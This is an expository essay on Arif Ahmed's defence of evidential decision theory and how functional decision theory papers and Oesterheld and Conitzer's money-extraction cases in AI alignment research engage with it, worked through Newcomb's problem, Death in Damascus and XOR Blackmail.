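# How AI alignment researchers have used Arif Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory

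## Evidential decision theory and Ahmed's case for it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her options. The standard answer is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two rules usually agree, because an act is usually evidence of a good outcome because it helps cause that outcome. They can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not help cause.

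Most philosophers who write on the subject favour CDT. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, defends EDT, and three of his works are relevant here. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) contains the full argument. *Newcomb's Problem* (2018) is a collection he edited and contributed a chapter to. *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) is a short introduction. The Office for Students (2023), England's university regulator, announced Ahmed as its first director for freedom of speech and academic freedom. He still held the post in November 2026, when Times Higher Education quoted him in *OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working* (2026).

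The dispute interests people who work on AI partly because software can easily end up in situations where the two theories lead to different choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that someone predicting an AI's behaviour may be able to read its source code, and that several agents may run the same code.

### The two formulas and Newcomb's problem

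Everitt and colleagues compare the theories. Let *a* be an act, *e* an outcome, *u(e)* its utility, and *s* a state of the world that the agent can neither observe nor affect.

EDT: maximise Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

CDT: maximise Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. The calculation treats the act as if it were set from outside, ignoring whatever normally causes it. The formulas differ only in the last factor, where EDT uses the probability of the hidden state given the act and CDT uses the state's unconditional probability. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, formalise both theories in much the same way, though they note that other versions exist. Ahmed argues against an older version of CDT by David Lewis, which weights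 hypotheses about what depends causally on the act by their unconditional probabilities. The difference does not matter for the cases below.

In his 2021 book Ahmed puts EDT as a slogan: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

Robert Nozick introduced the standard test case in print in 1969. In Newcomb's problem an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take that box alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Then EDT gives:

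One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under CDT, the contents of the box do not depend on the choice. If the agent's probability that the million is there is *p*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

EDT would favour taking one box even if the predictor were much less accurate than this. With these prizes, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

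Two-boxers usually appeal to causal dominance, the principle that an act is better if it does better in every state the agent cannot causally affect. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. Without one, a student could argue that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather not have spent the week revising, and that she should therefore not revise. Causalists block this argument by pointing out that revising affects the result. Paul Weirich (2015) explains in his review *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that Ahmed blocks it by requiring the states to be evidentially independent of the acts. Both restrictions block the student's argument, but only the causal one permits the dominance argument for two-boxing, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle the dispute.

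Philosophers have never agreed on Newcomb's problem. Jack Spencer's review *Newcomb's Problem* cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 55 per cent of respondents took a side. Of those, roughly 40 per cent were one-boxers and 60 per cent two-boxers.

### Who owes whom an example

Ahmed begins his 2014 preface with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition", but he defends only the claim that it is pointless. He accepts that causal relations exist and asks whether beliefs about them ever help anyone to choose. Causalism is the view that they do, and evidentialism is his name for the view that only the evidential bearing of acts on outcomes matters to choice.

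Ahmed argues in the book that the burden of proof is on defenders of CDT. To use EDT, an agent needs her probabilities and utilities, and to use CDT she also needs a view about what causes what. EDT is therefore the simpler theory, so defenders of CDT should produce a case where causal information leads to a better choice. Ahmed goes through the candidate cases and argues that in some the two theories give the same advice, and that in the others they differ and CDT does worse.

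The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed the book on his blog in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* and was only partly persuaded by Ahmed's appeal to simplicity. He argued that EDT looks easier to calculate because Ahmed starts from a ranking of propositions by how welcome they would be as news, and that CDT would be easier if we started instead from a ranking by how good it would be if they were true. He conceded that EDT is conceptually simpler. His assessment seems fair, and it means that Ahmed's argument for EDT has to rest mainly on the cases.

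Ahmed thinks Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for either side, because people's intuitions about it differ and because the situation is science fiction. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disputes the second point. He argues that a predictor only accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree could rely on ordinary statistical patterns, and he thinks one should clearly take both boxes in that case. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so she could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and CDT would also recommend taking one box.

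In the book's fourth chapter, Ahmed looks for realistic cases in medicine, economics and psychology where EDT and CDT disagree, and finds only one kind, the Prisoners' Dilemma between similar players. Suppose each of two people can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves hers. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the other player in place of the predictor. As in that problem, EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if a player is more than 50.05 per cent confident that the other will choose as she does. CDT recommends taking it. Neither answer is obviously wrong, so defenders of CDT still lack a clear counterexample to EDT.

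Ahmed then argues against causal decision theory with cases of his own. In one, Betting on the Past, the agent bets on the earlier state of the world that determined their choice. In another, the agent bets on the readings of a quantum-mechanical device. *Dicing with Death*, an article from the same year, adds a case in which the agent tries to escape a good predictor.

### The tickle defence

The best-known proposed counterexample to EDT is the Smoking Lesion. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer. The two are correlated because a lesion causes each of them separately. She would get a little enjoyment from smoking but would hate to get cancer. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. But smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain.

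Ahmed's answer is the tickle defence, the argument that an agent who knows her own desires and beliefs gets no further bad news from an act that they cause. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 20 per cent of non-smokers do. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them an urge. Suppose also that nine in ten people who feel the urge have the lesion, compared with one in ten people who don't, and that within each group smokers and abstainers have it equally often. Susan can tell whether she feels the urge. If she does, her probability of having the lesion is 90 per cent whether or not she smokes. If she doesn't, it is 10 per cent either way. The 80 and 20 per cent figures apply only when one doesn't know whether a person feels the urge. EDT uses all of Susan's evidence, so the only remaining consideration is that she likes smoking,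 and EDT recommends that she smoke, as CDT does.

The defence requires that the lesion produce smoking only through the agent's desires and beliefs, and that the agent know enough about them.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke turns into smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, accepts this. A lesion that affects the reasoning itself is harder to deal with. If it made people more receptive to causal decision theory, for example, carriers would smoke because they found dominance arguments convincing. Even if Susan knew all her desires, deciding to smoke could still be evidence that she had the lesion. EDT would then recommend abstaining, and Ahmed's defence would not apply. He could rightly say that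 this is no longer a realistic story about smoking, but he would be conceding that his defence depends on the details of the mechanism.

Schwarz challenges the second premise more forcefully. He argues that decision theory requires an agent to choose what is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she can do without knowing what they are. In his amended story, the gene produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so everyone with the gene smokes. The agent lacks the gene but does not know this. If she abstains, she can be confident that she is healthy, so EDT recommends abstaining, which Schwarz considers clearly bad advice. The agent must be unable to tell whether she has an overwhelming craving, which is a demanding assumption. Schwarz was not entirely sure that the case is coherent, but he argued that a coherent case is a problem for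 EDT even if it is unrealistic.

In the AI literature, Everitt and colleagues use a problem similar to the Smoking Lesion, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. They conclude that EDT recommends not petting it. On Ahmed's account, this conclusion is premature, because an agent can notice her own fondness for cats before she decides.

Ellery Eells, who developed an earlier form of the defence, thought that the same move leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, he held that a common cause can influence a person's acts only through her beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows these should regard her choice and the prediction as independent. Ahmed does not draw this conclusion, and the usual statement of the problem leaves little room for it. Neal explicitly requires that the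 predictor's accuracy, given the choice, stay the same whatever else the participant knows about herself, so no tickle can make the choice irrelevant to the prediction.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Ahmed and Huw Price stated it carefully in 2012, and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reproduces their version. They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and that everyone can see this, so CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to an option that foreseeably does worse.

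Causalists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Weirich notes that they accept that an agent who sees the problem coming should turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can. They deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the boxes are in front of her. In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz explains that the statistics don't persuade him because the rich one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the poor two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. He compares this to a dinner at which known causalists may order from a five-star menu while evidentialists must pick between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but that isn't evidence for or against either decision theory.

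Ahmed accepts that every two-boxer gets more than she would have got by taking one box, but he denies that this matters. He says causalists just have an intuition that it does, and they hold on to it despite a long record of doing worse than one-boxers.

Ahmed also tries to show that causalists cannot maintain their reply consistently. It seems to rest on the principle that an option is irrational if you know that some alternative would have left you better off, given your situation. In his Newcomb Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is right more than three times in four, betting that the prediction was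 right has the higher expected payoff, so both theories favour it. Yet whatever the prediction was, making the opposite choice at both stages would have brought in $50 more. EDT also violates the principle here, but Ahmed never relied on it. Weirich answers that causalists can keep the principle for single choices and drop it for sequences, because an agent directly controls only the choice she is now making. This restriction is principled, but it makes the original intuition seem less straightforward.

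In his chapter for the 2018 volume, Ahmed responded to the complaint about unequal choices. He agreed that one should compare only people with equal opportunities, but disputed what counts as an opportunity. On the causal reading, an opportunity is roughly a prize that the agent gets or would have had a real chance of getting had she acted otherwise. One-boxers and two-boxers then mostly have different opportunities. On Ahmed's evidential reading, an opportunity is a possibility that the agent considers more or less likely depending on what she intends to do. If the predictor is fallible, everyone who faces Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities in this sense, and the one-boxers are richer. Spencer objects that, on this reading, one could improve poor people's opportunities by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich.

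Evidentialists also end up poorer in some cases. Frank Arntzenius imagined someone betting on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees win nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks better, because it wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. An evidentialist therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Ahmed answers that "foreseeably" has to mean foreseeable on the agent's evidence when she bets, and that the evidentialist chooses well by this standard. Schwarz thinks this reply assumes EDT, since judging choices by their expected return given the agent's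 evidence is already judging them by EDT. Causalists and defenders of functional decision theory, he argues, assume their own standards in the same way. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

Weatherson built a case meant to leave less room for Ahmed's answer. A player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin fell, and she profits enormously if it fell heads and he guesses wrong. A follower of EDT says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and averages 42 units. A follower of a recent causal theory, due to Dmitri Gallow, always says "Up", which reveals nothing, and averages 127. The two players choose differently only on tails, when they have the same evidence. Weatherson takes this to show that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from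 riches, but not that EDT is false. He leaves open whether the argument is available to people who assess an agent's whole way of deciding instead of her single choices, such as Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares.

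## Ahmed in the functional decision theory paper

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. They propose a third theory because they think EDT and CDT both fail. Like Everitt and colleagues, they expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems. They cite Ahmed three times, always for a point against CDT, and do not mention him when they argue against EDT.

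### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function. When two physical systems do this, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, and the owner of one had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

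Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Writing F for that output, and otherwise using the same notation as for EDT and CDT:

FDT: maximise Σₑ P(e | do(F = a)) u(e)

A follower of CDT imagines a different act and lets only its effects change, whereas a follower of FDT imagines a different F and lets everything that depends on F change, including other people's predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect worked out F in advance. A follower of FDT who imagines taking both boxes must therefore imagine that the opaque box is probably empty, so FDT recommends taking only the opaque box. In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion does not depend on F, so FDT recommends smoking.

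The "do" in this formula is a problem because a deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input. Supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from them. They also have no method for discovering which things subjunctively depend on which, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They stipulate the dependencies in their examples.

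### Dicing with Death

In their overview, Yudkowsky and Soares write that agents who follow CDT earn more than those who follow EDT in some dilemmas, citing Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and less in others, citing Ahmed's 2014 book. They think this casts doubt on both theories, since someone who switched between them at the right moments could beat both. Ahmed would accept only the second claim, since he argues in the book that it is never better to follow CDT than EDT.

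The other two citations concern Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper made into a decision problem in 1978. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written in his appointment book which city he will visit, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she survives only if Death goes to the other city. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. FDT recommends staying, because she will die in either city and staying saves her $1,000.

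CDT gives no stable answer. The agent cannot affect what is in the book, so CDT requires her to hold it fixed while she compares her options. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better. Once she expects to flee, staying looks better. The causal decision theorist James Joyce proposed that she should keep revising her beliefs until the options look equally good. Let *q* be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Since Death predicts perfectly, *q* is also her probability that she will stay. The causal expected values are:

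Stay: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

Flee: q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

These are equal when 2,000,000*q* = 1,001,000, which gives *q* = 0.5005. She ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay, and she picks a city at those odds by some mental randomising that Death can foresee. She dies either way, and nearly half the time she also pays $1,000 for the journey.

In Ahmed's article "Dicing with Death", the agent can also pay a small fee to let a coin decide where she goes. Death can predict whether she will use the coin but not how it will land. In the original payoffs, which Yucheng Lu (2018) reproduces in *On Dicing with Death*, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and both cities are free. The coin gives her an even chance of survival, and without it she is almost certain to die, so EDT recommends it. Ahmed thinks this is plainly correct. But CDT never recommends the coin. If *q* is her probability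 that Death will be in Damascus, CDT values going to Aleppo at 10*q* and staying at 10(1 − *q*). These values average 5, so at least one city is always worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the agent a truly random coin for $1. Under CDT, tossing it is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus the dollar. That average is $499,500 whatever *q* is, so the coin is worth $499,499 and one of the cities always looks better than the coin. (They value randomising at $500,500 because there they count the $1,000 as a gain from staying rather than a cost of fleeing.) Under EDT and FDT, the coin is also worth $499,499, but staying is worth nothing, so both theories recommend buying it.

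The CDT agent knows she will die if she refuses the coin. She refuses anyway because under CDT she evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of her choice, and on that assumption one of the cities always offers at least an even chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". They refer readers to "Dicing with Death" for more on agents who randomise, and they note that Ahmed raised similar concerns in his book. They also say this mistake could be used to take money from CDT agents repeatedly, but they don't show how. The entry *Death in Damascus* on Arbital, an online reference site, gives a simple example of a bad purchase, a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. An agent who reasons as if she had an even chance of survival would value the ticket at $5.50 and buy it, though she is certain to die.

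*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) relies more heavily on Ahmed. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the longer FDT paper, the article grew out of material cut from early drafts of that paper. Levinstein and Soares rename Ahmed's case Random Coin and use it as their main motivation for FDT. They concede that it may refute only CDT as Joyce and Frank Arntzenius develop it, and that some other version might recommend buying the coin. They therefore add Death on Olympus, a case meant to work against every standard version of CDT.

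In this case the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. In either city she gets $1,000 if she avoids Death and nothing if she doesn't. On Olympus she loses $1 overall if she avoids Death, but gains $500 if he finds her, because she then gets to talk to the gods. Wherever Death goes, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so causal dominance rules out climbing. But Death predicts her perfectly and will be wherever she is, so she gets $500 if she climbs and nothing if she goes to a city.

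EDT also recommends buying the coin and climbing the mountain. Levinstein and Soares accept this but say EDT gets these cases right for the wrong reason, because it gives the same weight to correlations they consider spurious. Ahmed's case therefore supports EDT as much as it supports FDT, and preferring FDT requires a different argument.

### Causalist replies

Lu agrees that CDT recommends against buying the coin and suggests that causalists can accept this. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can ignore how likely the million is to be there, but in Dicing with Death the better city depends on where Death is likely to be, so the agent needs some view about how Death makes his predictions. Lu argues that the story is incoherent, or at least incomplete, until we explain how Death can foresee so much but not a coin toss. He thinks that once we do, it is no longer clear that one should buy the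 coin.

Levinstein and Soares suggest that Death might run a copy of the agent's decision procedure. That explanation seems enough to make the story coherent. A copy would reproduce any randomising the agent does in her head, but it would not reveal how an indeterministic coin will land.

In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz points out that something has to break the tie if a CDT agent ends her deliberation undecided, and that Ahmed assumes Death can predict this tie-breaker but not the coin. If Death could predict neither, the undecided agent would average 5 and save the fee. If he could predict the coin but not the tie-breaker, she would still average 5, while a follower of EDT might go straight to Aleppo and get nothing. Ahmed's result therefore depends on this assumption, but one case is enough for a counterexample, and Schwarz goes on to consider that case directly.

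Schwarz concludes that CDT then endorses no option, not even tossing the coin, which he finds awkward but defensible. Suppose that the agent would lose both arms by tossing the coin. If she is confident that she will toss it, she should think that Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with her arms intact. Schwarz allows that CDT might need an extra rule for cases with no stable choice. He suggests a measure for ranking unstable choices, and it ranks deciding to toss the coin highest, which is the answer Ahmed wanted.

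### The case against EDT

In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT achieves more utility than EDT in the Smoking Lesion. Later in the paper they largely withdraw the example. They accept that the tickle defence, which they credit to Ellery Eells, answers it, and they recommend that philosophers stop using it. They also point out that if everyone followed EDT and therefore abstained, smoking would not correlate with the lesion.

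This concession weakens their case for FDT more than they acknowledge. Like Eells, they think the defence also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They then credit FDT with recommending both smoking and one-boxing under a single rule, but Ahmed's version of EDT already does this.

The paper offers two replacements for the Smoking Lesion. In the Cosmic Ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her, and she can expect to lose $900 overall. EDT therefore recommends taking the $1, which confirms her belief that she almost always takes it.

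The example works only if the agent starts out nearly certain that she will take the $1. If a ray strikes one time in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only if she thinks her chance of choosing the $100 is less than about nine in a million. Ahmed could also answer as he did to Bas van Fraassen's example of a lesion that interferes between intention and act. If the ray works in that way, her real options are to try for the $1 or to try for the $100, and trying for the $100 is not evidence of a ray. This answer would not help if the ray changed the decision itself.

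XOR Blackmail is harder to answer. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", true when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. The possibilities are:

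| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

If the letter arrives and she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If it arrives and she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not remove termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because her decision procedure affects when she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. If one in a hundred such houses has termites, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000.

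The tickle defence does not help evidential decision theory in XOR Blackmail. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking stops being evidence of the lesion once Susan knows about her urge. In XOR Blackmail, the correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter. Before the letter arrives, an agent's willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. Once it has arrived, paying logically implies that there are none, whatever she knows about her own desires. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge".

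Levinstein and Soares also reject EDT because of XOR Blackmail. The manuscript of their article cites "Dicing with Death" but not Ahmed's book, and does not discuss his defence of EDT.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Ahmed's writing on another case, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, suggests how he might respond. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. The agent sees the million. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the agent would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

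FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and that the agent would take both boxes if she saw the second one empty. The two possible outputs of her procedure for the case where she sees the million are worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She uses these figures even though she can see the money. The predictor ran through her reasoning before filling the box, so she imagines that if her procedure gave the other answer, she would probably be looking at an empty box.

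Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of EDT and CDT would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the prediction. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning what is in the box. They also compare the case to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 in the city, and he can nearly always detect a lie. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money once she is in the city, so he leaves a hitchhiker who follows either theory to die. Many people think she should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure.

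Ahmed discussed the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem in his 2014 book, three years before the FDT paper. He wrote that everyone should agree on taking both boxes, whatever is in them. One-boxers do better on average among everyone who faces the problem, but the agent knows she is one of the people who can see a million dollars, and among those people two-boxers get $1,000 more. The argument from riches therefore applies to the ordinary version, where the agent doesn't know whether the million is there, but not to this one.

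The same reasoning would support paying in XOR Blackmail. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Ahmed could say that this is the right comparison for someone holding the letter. But before any letter came, a follower of EDT would want to bind herself to refuse. Whether that is a serious defect depends on whether one should judge a choice by the evidence available when making it or by the policy one would have adopted in advance, and XOR Blackmail cannot settle that question.

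### Criticism of FDT from philosophers

Causalists side with Ahmed on the transparent boxes. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and included parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane". He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

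He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT looks superior only if we also count how often different agents are blackmailed, and even then it can do badly. In his example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable, while a follower of CDT would have a much better life.

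Schwarz is just as concerned about counterpossibles. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking both would imply that the second box is empty and also that it contains a million. FDT needs some other way of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply one. Schwarz recommended revising and resubmitting the paper, but the journal rejected it.

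The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* because many people in the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs such as LessWrong, took the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. He noted that the academics had said little about it publicly and named only one exception.

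## Oesterheld and Conitzer on extracting money from causal decision theorists

### Ahmed's quantum wager

Dicing with Death needs a predictor with almost supernatural powers, but in his 2014 book Ahmed also describes a wager against CDT that needs only a physics laboratory. On each run, a source sends a pair of particles to two receivers that cannot communicate. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The readings always match when both switches are on the same setting, but only 25 per cent of the time when the settings differ. Physicists have confirmed correlations of this kind very precisely.

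On each run, the agent picks two different settings and makes one of two bets. A bet that the readings will differ pays $1 and wins 75 per cent of the time, so it is worth 75 cents. A bet that they will match pays $2 and wins 25 per cent of the time, so it is worth 50 cents. EDT recommends betting that they will differ, which earns an average of 25 cents more per run than betting that they will match.

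Ahmed argues that CDT permits the bet on a match, provided that events at the two receivers are causally independent. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, develop the argument for three of eight possible explanations of the correlations. The easiest to follow is that each pair of particles carries a hidden list of answers, one for each setting, and that the list correlates with the chosen settings without any causal link. There are three settings but only two possible answers, so on any list at least two settings share an answer. If the agent holds the list fixed, as CDT requires, and has no reason to treat one pair of settings differently from another, she must give a match a probability of at least one third. Under CDT, the bet on a match is therefore worth at least 67 cents to her, and the other bet at most 67 cents.

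If the probability is exactly one third, the bets are tied, and CDT permits the worse bet without requiring it. Ahmed publicly challenged defenders of CDT who accept his premise to play against him, expecting to win a dollar every four runs. A causalist could accept the challenge and break the tie by "arbitrarily" choosing the better bet every time. But if a match paid $2.10, there would be no tie to break. CDT would favour betting on a match, although at the observed frequencies that bet would be worth only 52.5 cents.

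Another way to avoid the conflict is to be unsure whether the receivers are causally independent. Ahmed and Caulton answer that, with suitable payoffs, the conflict arises for anyone who gives any of the three explanations some credence. They concede that it does not arise on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reject the whole argument. (William Harper introduced Death in Damascus with Allan Gibbard.) They say that a follower of CDT should match her beliefs to the objective chances, which quantum theory gives as 75 and 25 per cent whatever causes the correlation. She should therefore bet as EDT recommends. Ahmed had suggested that the chances relevant to CDT could vary from run to run and so need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues reply that this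 would not help, because if the chances on every run met his independence conditions, and the settings did not depend on the state of the particles, the long-run frequencies would have to stay within a limit called a Bell inequality, which experiments have shown they exceed.

This reply saves CDT from the wager by letting it consider correlations that are lawlike but not causal. Ahmed could welcome that, since he denies that causation is what matters to choice. Causalists would also need to explain why a correlation with a distant receiver counts when a correlation with a reliable predictor does not.

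### Adversarial Offer

An agent who makes the worse bet in Ahmed's wager still wins money, but less of it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which a follower of CDT pays for a losing bet. They thought such a case would be harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, where causalists can say that the predictor gave them worse options, because the agent could have declined the bet and kept his money. Caspar Oesterheld, who often writes about decision theory for AI alignment researchers, was Vincent Conitzer's doctoral student at Duke University at the time.

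In their case, Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer can take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75 per cent accurate, and he has no means of randomising that she cannot foresee. Whichever box he buys, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains the money:

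0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying neither box. Under CDT, the buyer must use the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

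P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀. At least one of them must therefore be a half or more, and CDT values that box at no less than:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So CDT recommends buying a box. As soon as the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

Even a seller who predicts correctly only 55 per cent of the time can make a profit, with any prize between $2 and about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, CDT values buying one of the boxes at 5 cents or more, while the buyer loses an average of 5.5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people follow patterns in rock-paper-scissors that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

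A seller who knows that someone follows CDT has a reason to make him an Adversarial Offer, because the seller profits from it. This makes the offer harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, which a causalist could dismiss because nobody is likely to face it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Ahmed had discussed this attitude to Newcomb's problem.

### A certain loss

A follower of CDT might not mind an expected loss, since the dispute is partly about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers over time that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The obvious method is to sell the buyer a box, which he will immediately regret buying, and then charge him a small fee to reverse the purchase. Citing Ahmed's book, they note that this may fail because a buyer who expects to reverse the purchase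 may not buy in the first place.

Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer before the sale instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that, for $0.20, she will not offer them. He knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. CDT therefore recommends paying the 20 cents, which is a certain loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from how the buyer will choose on Tuesday.

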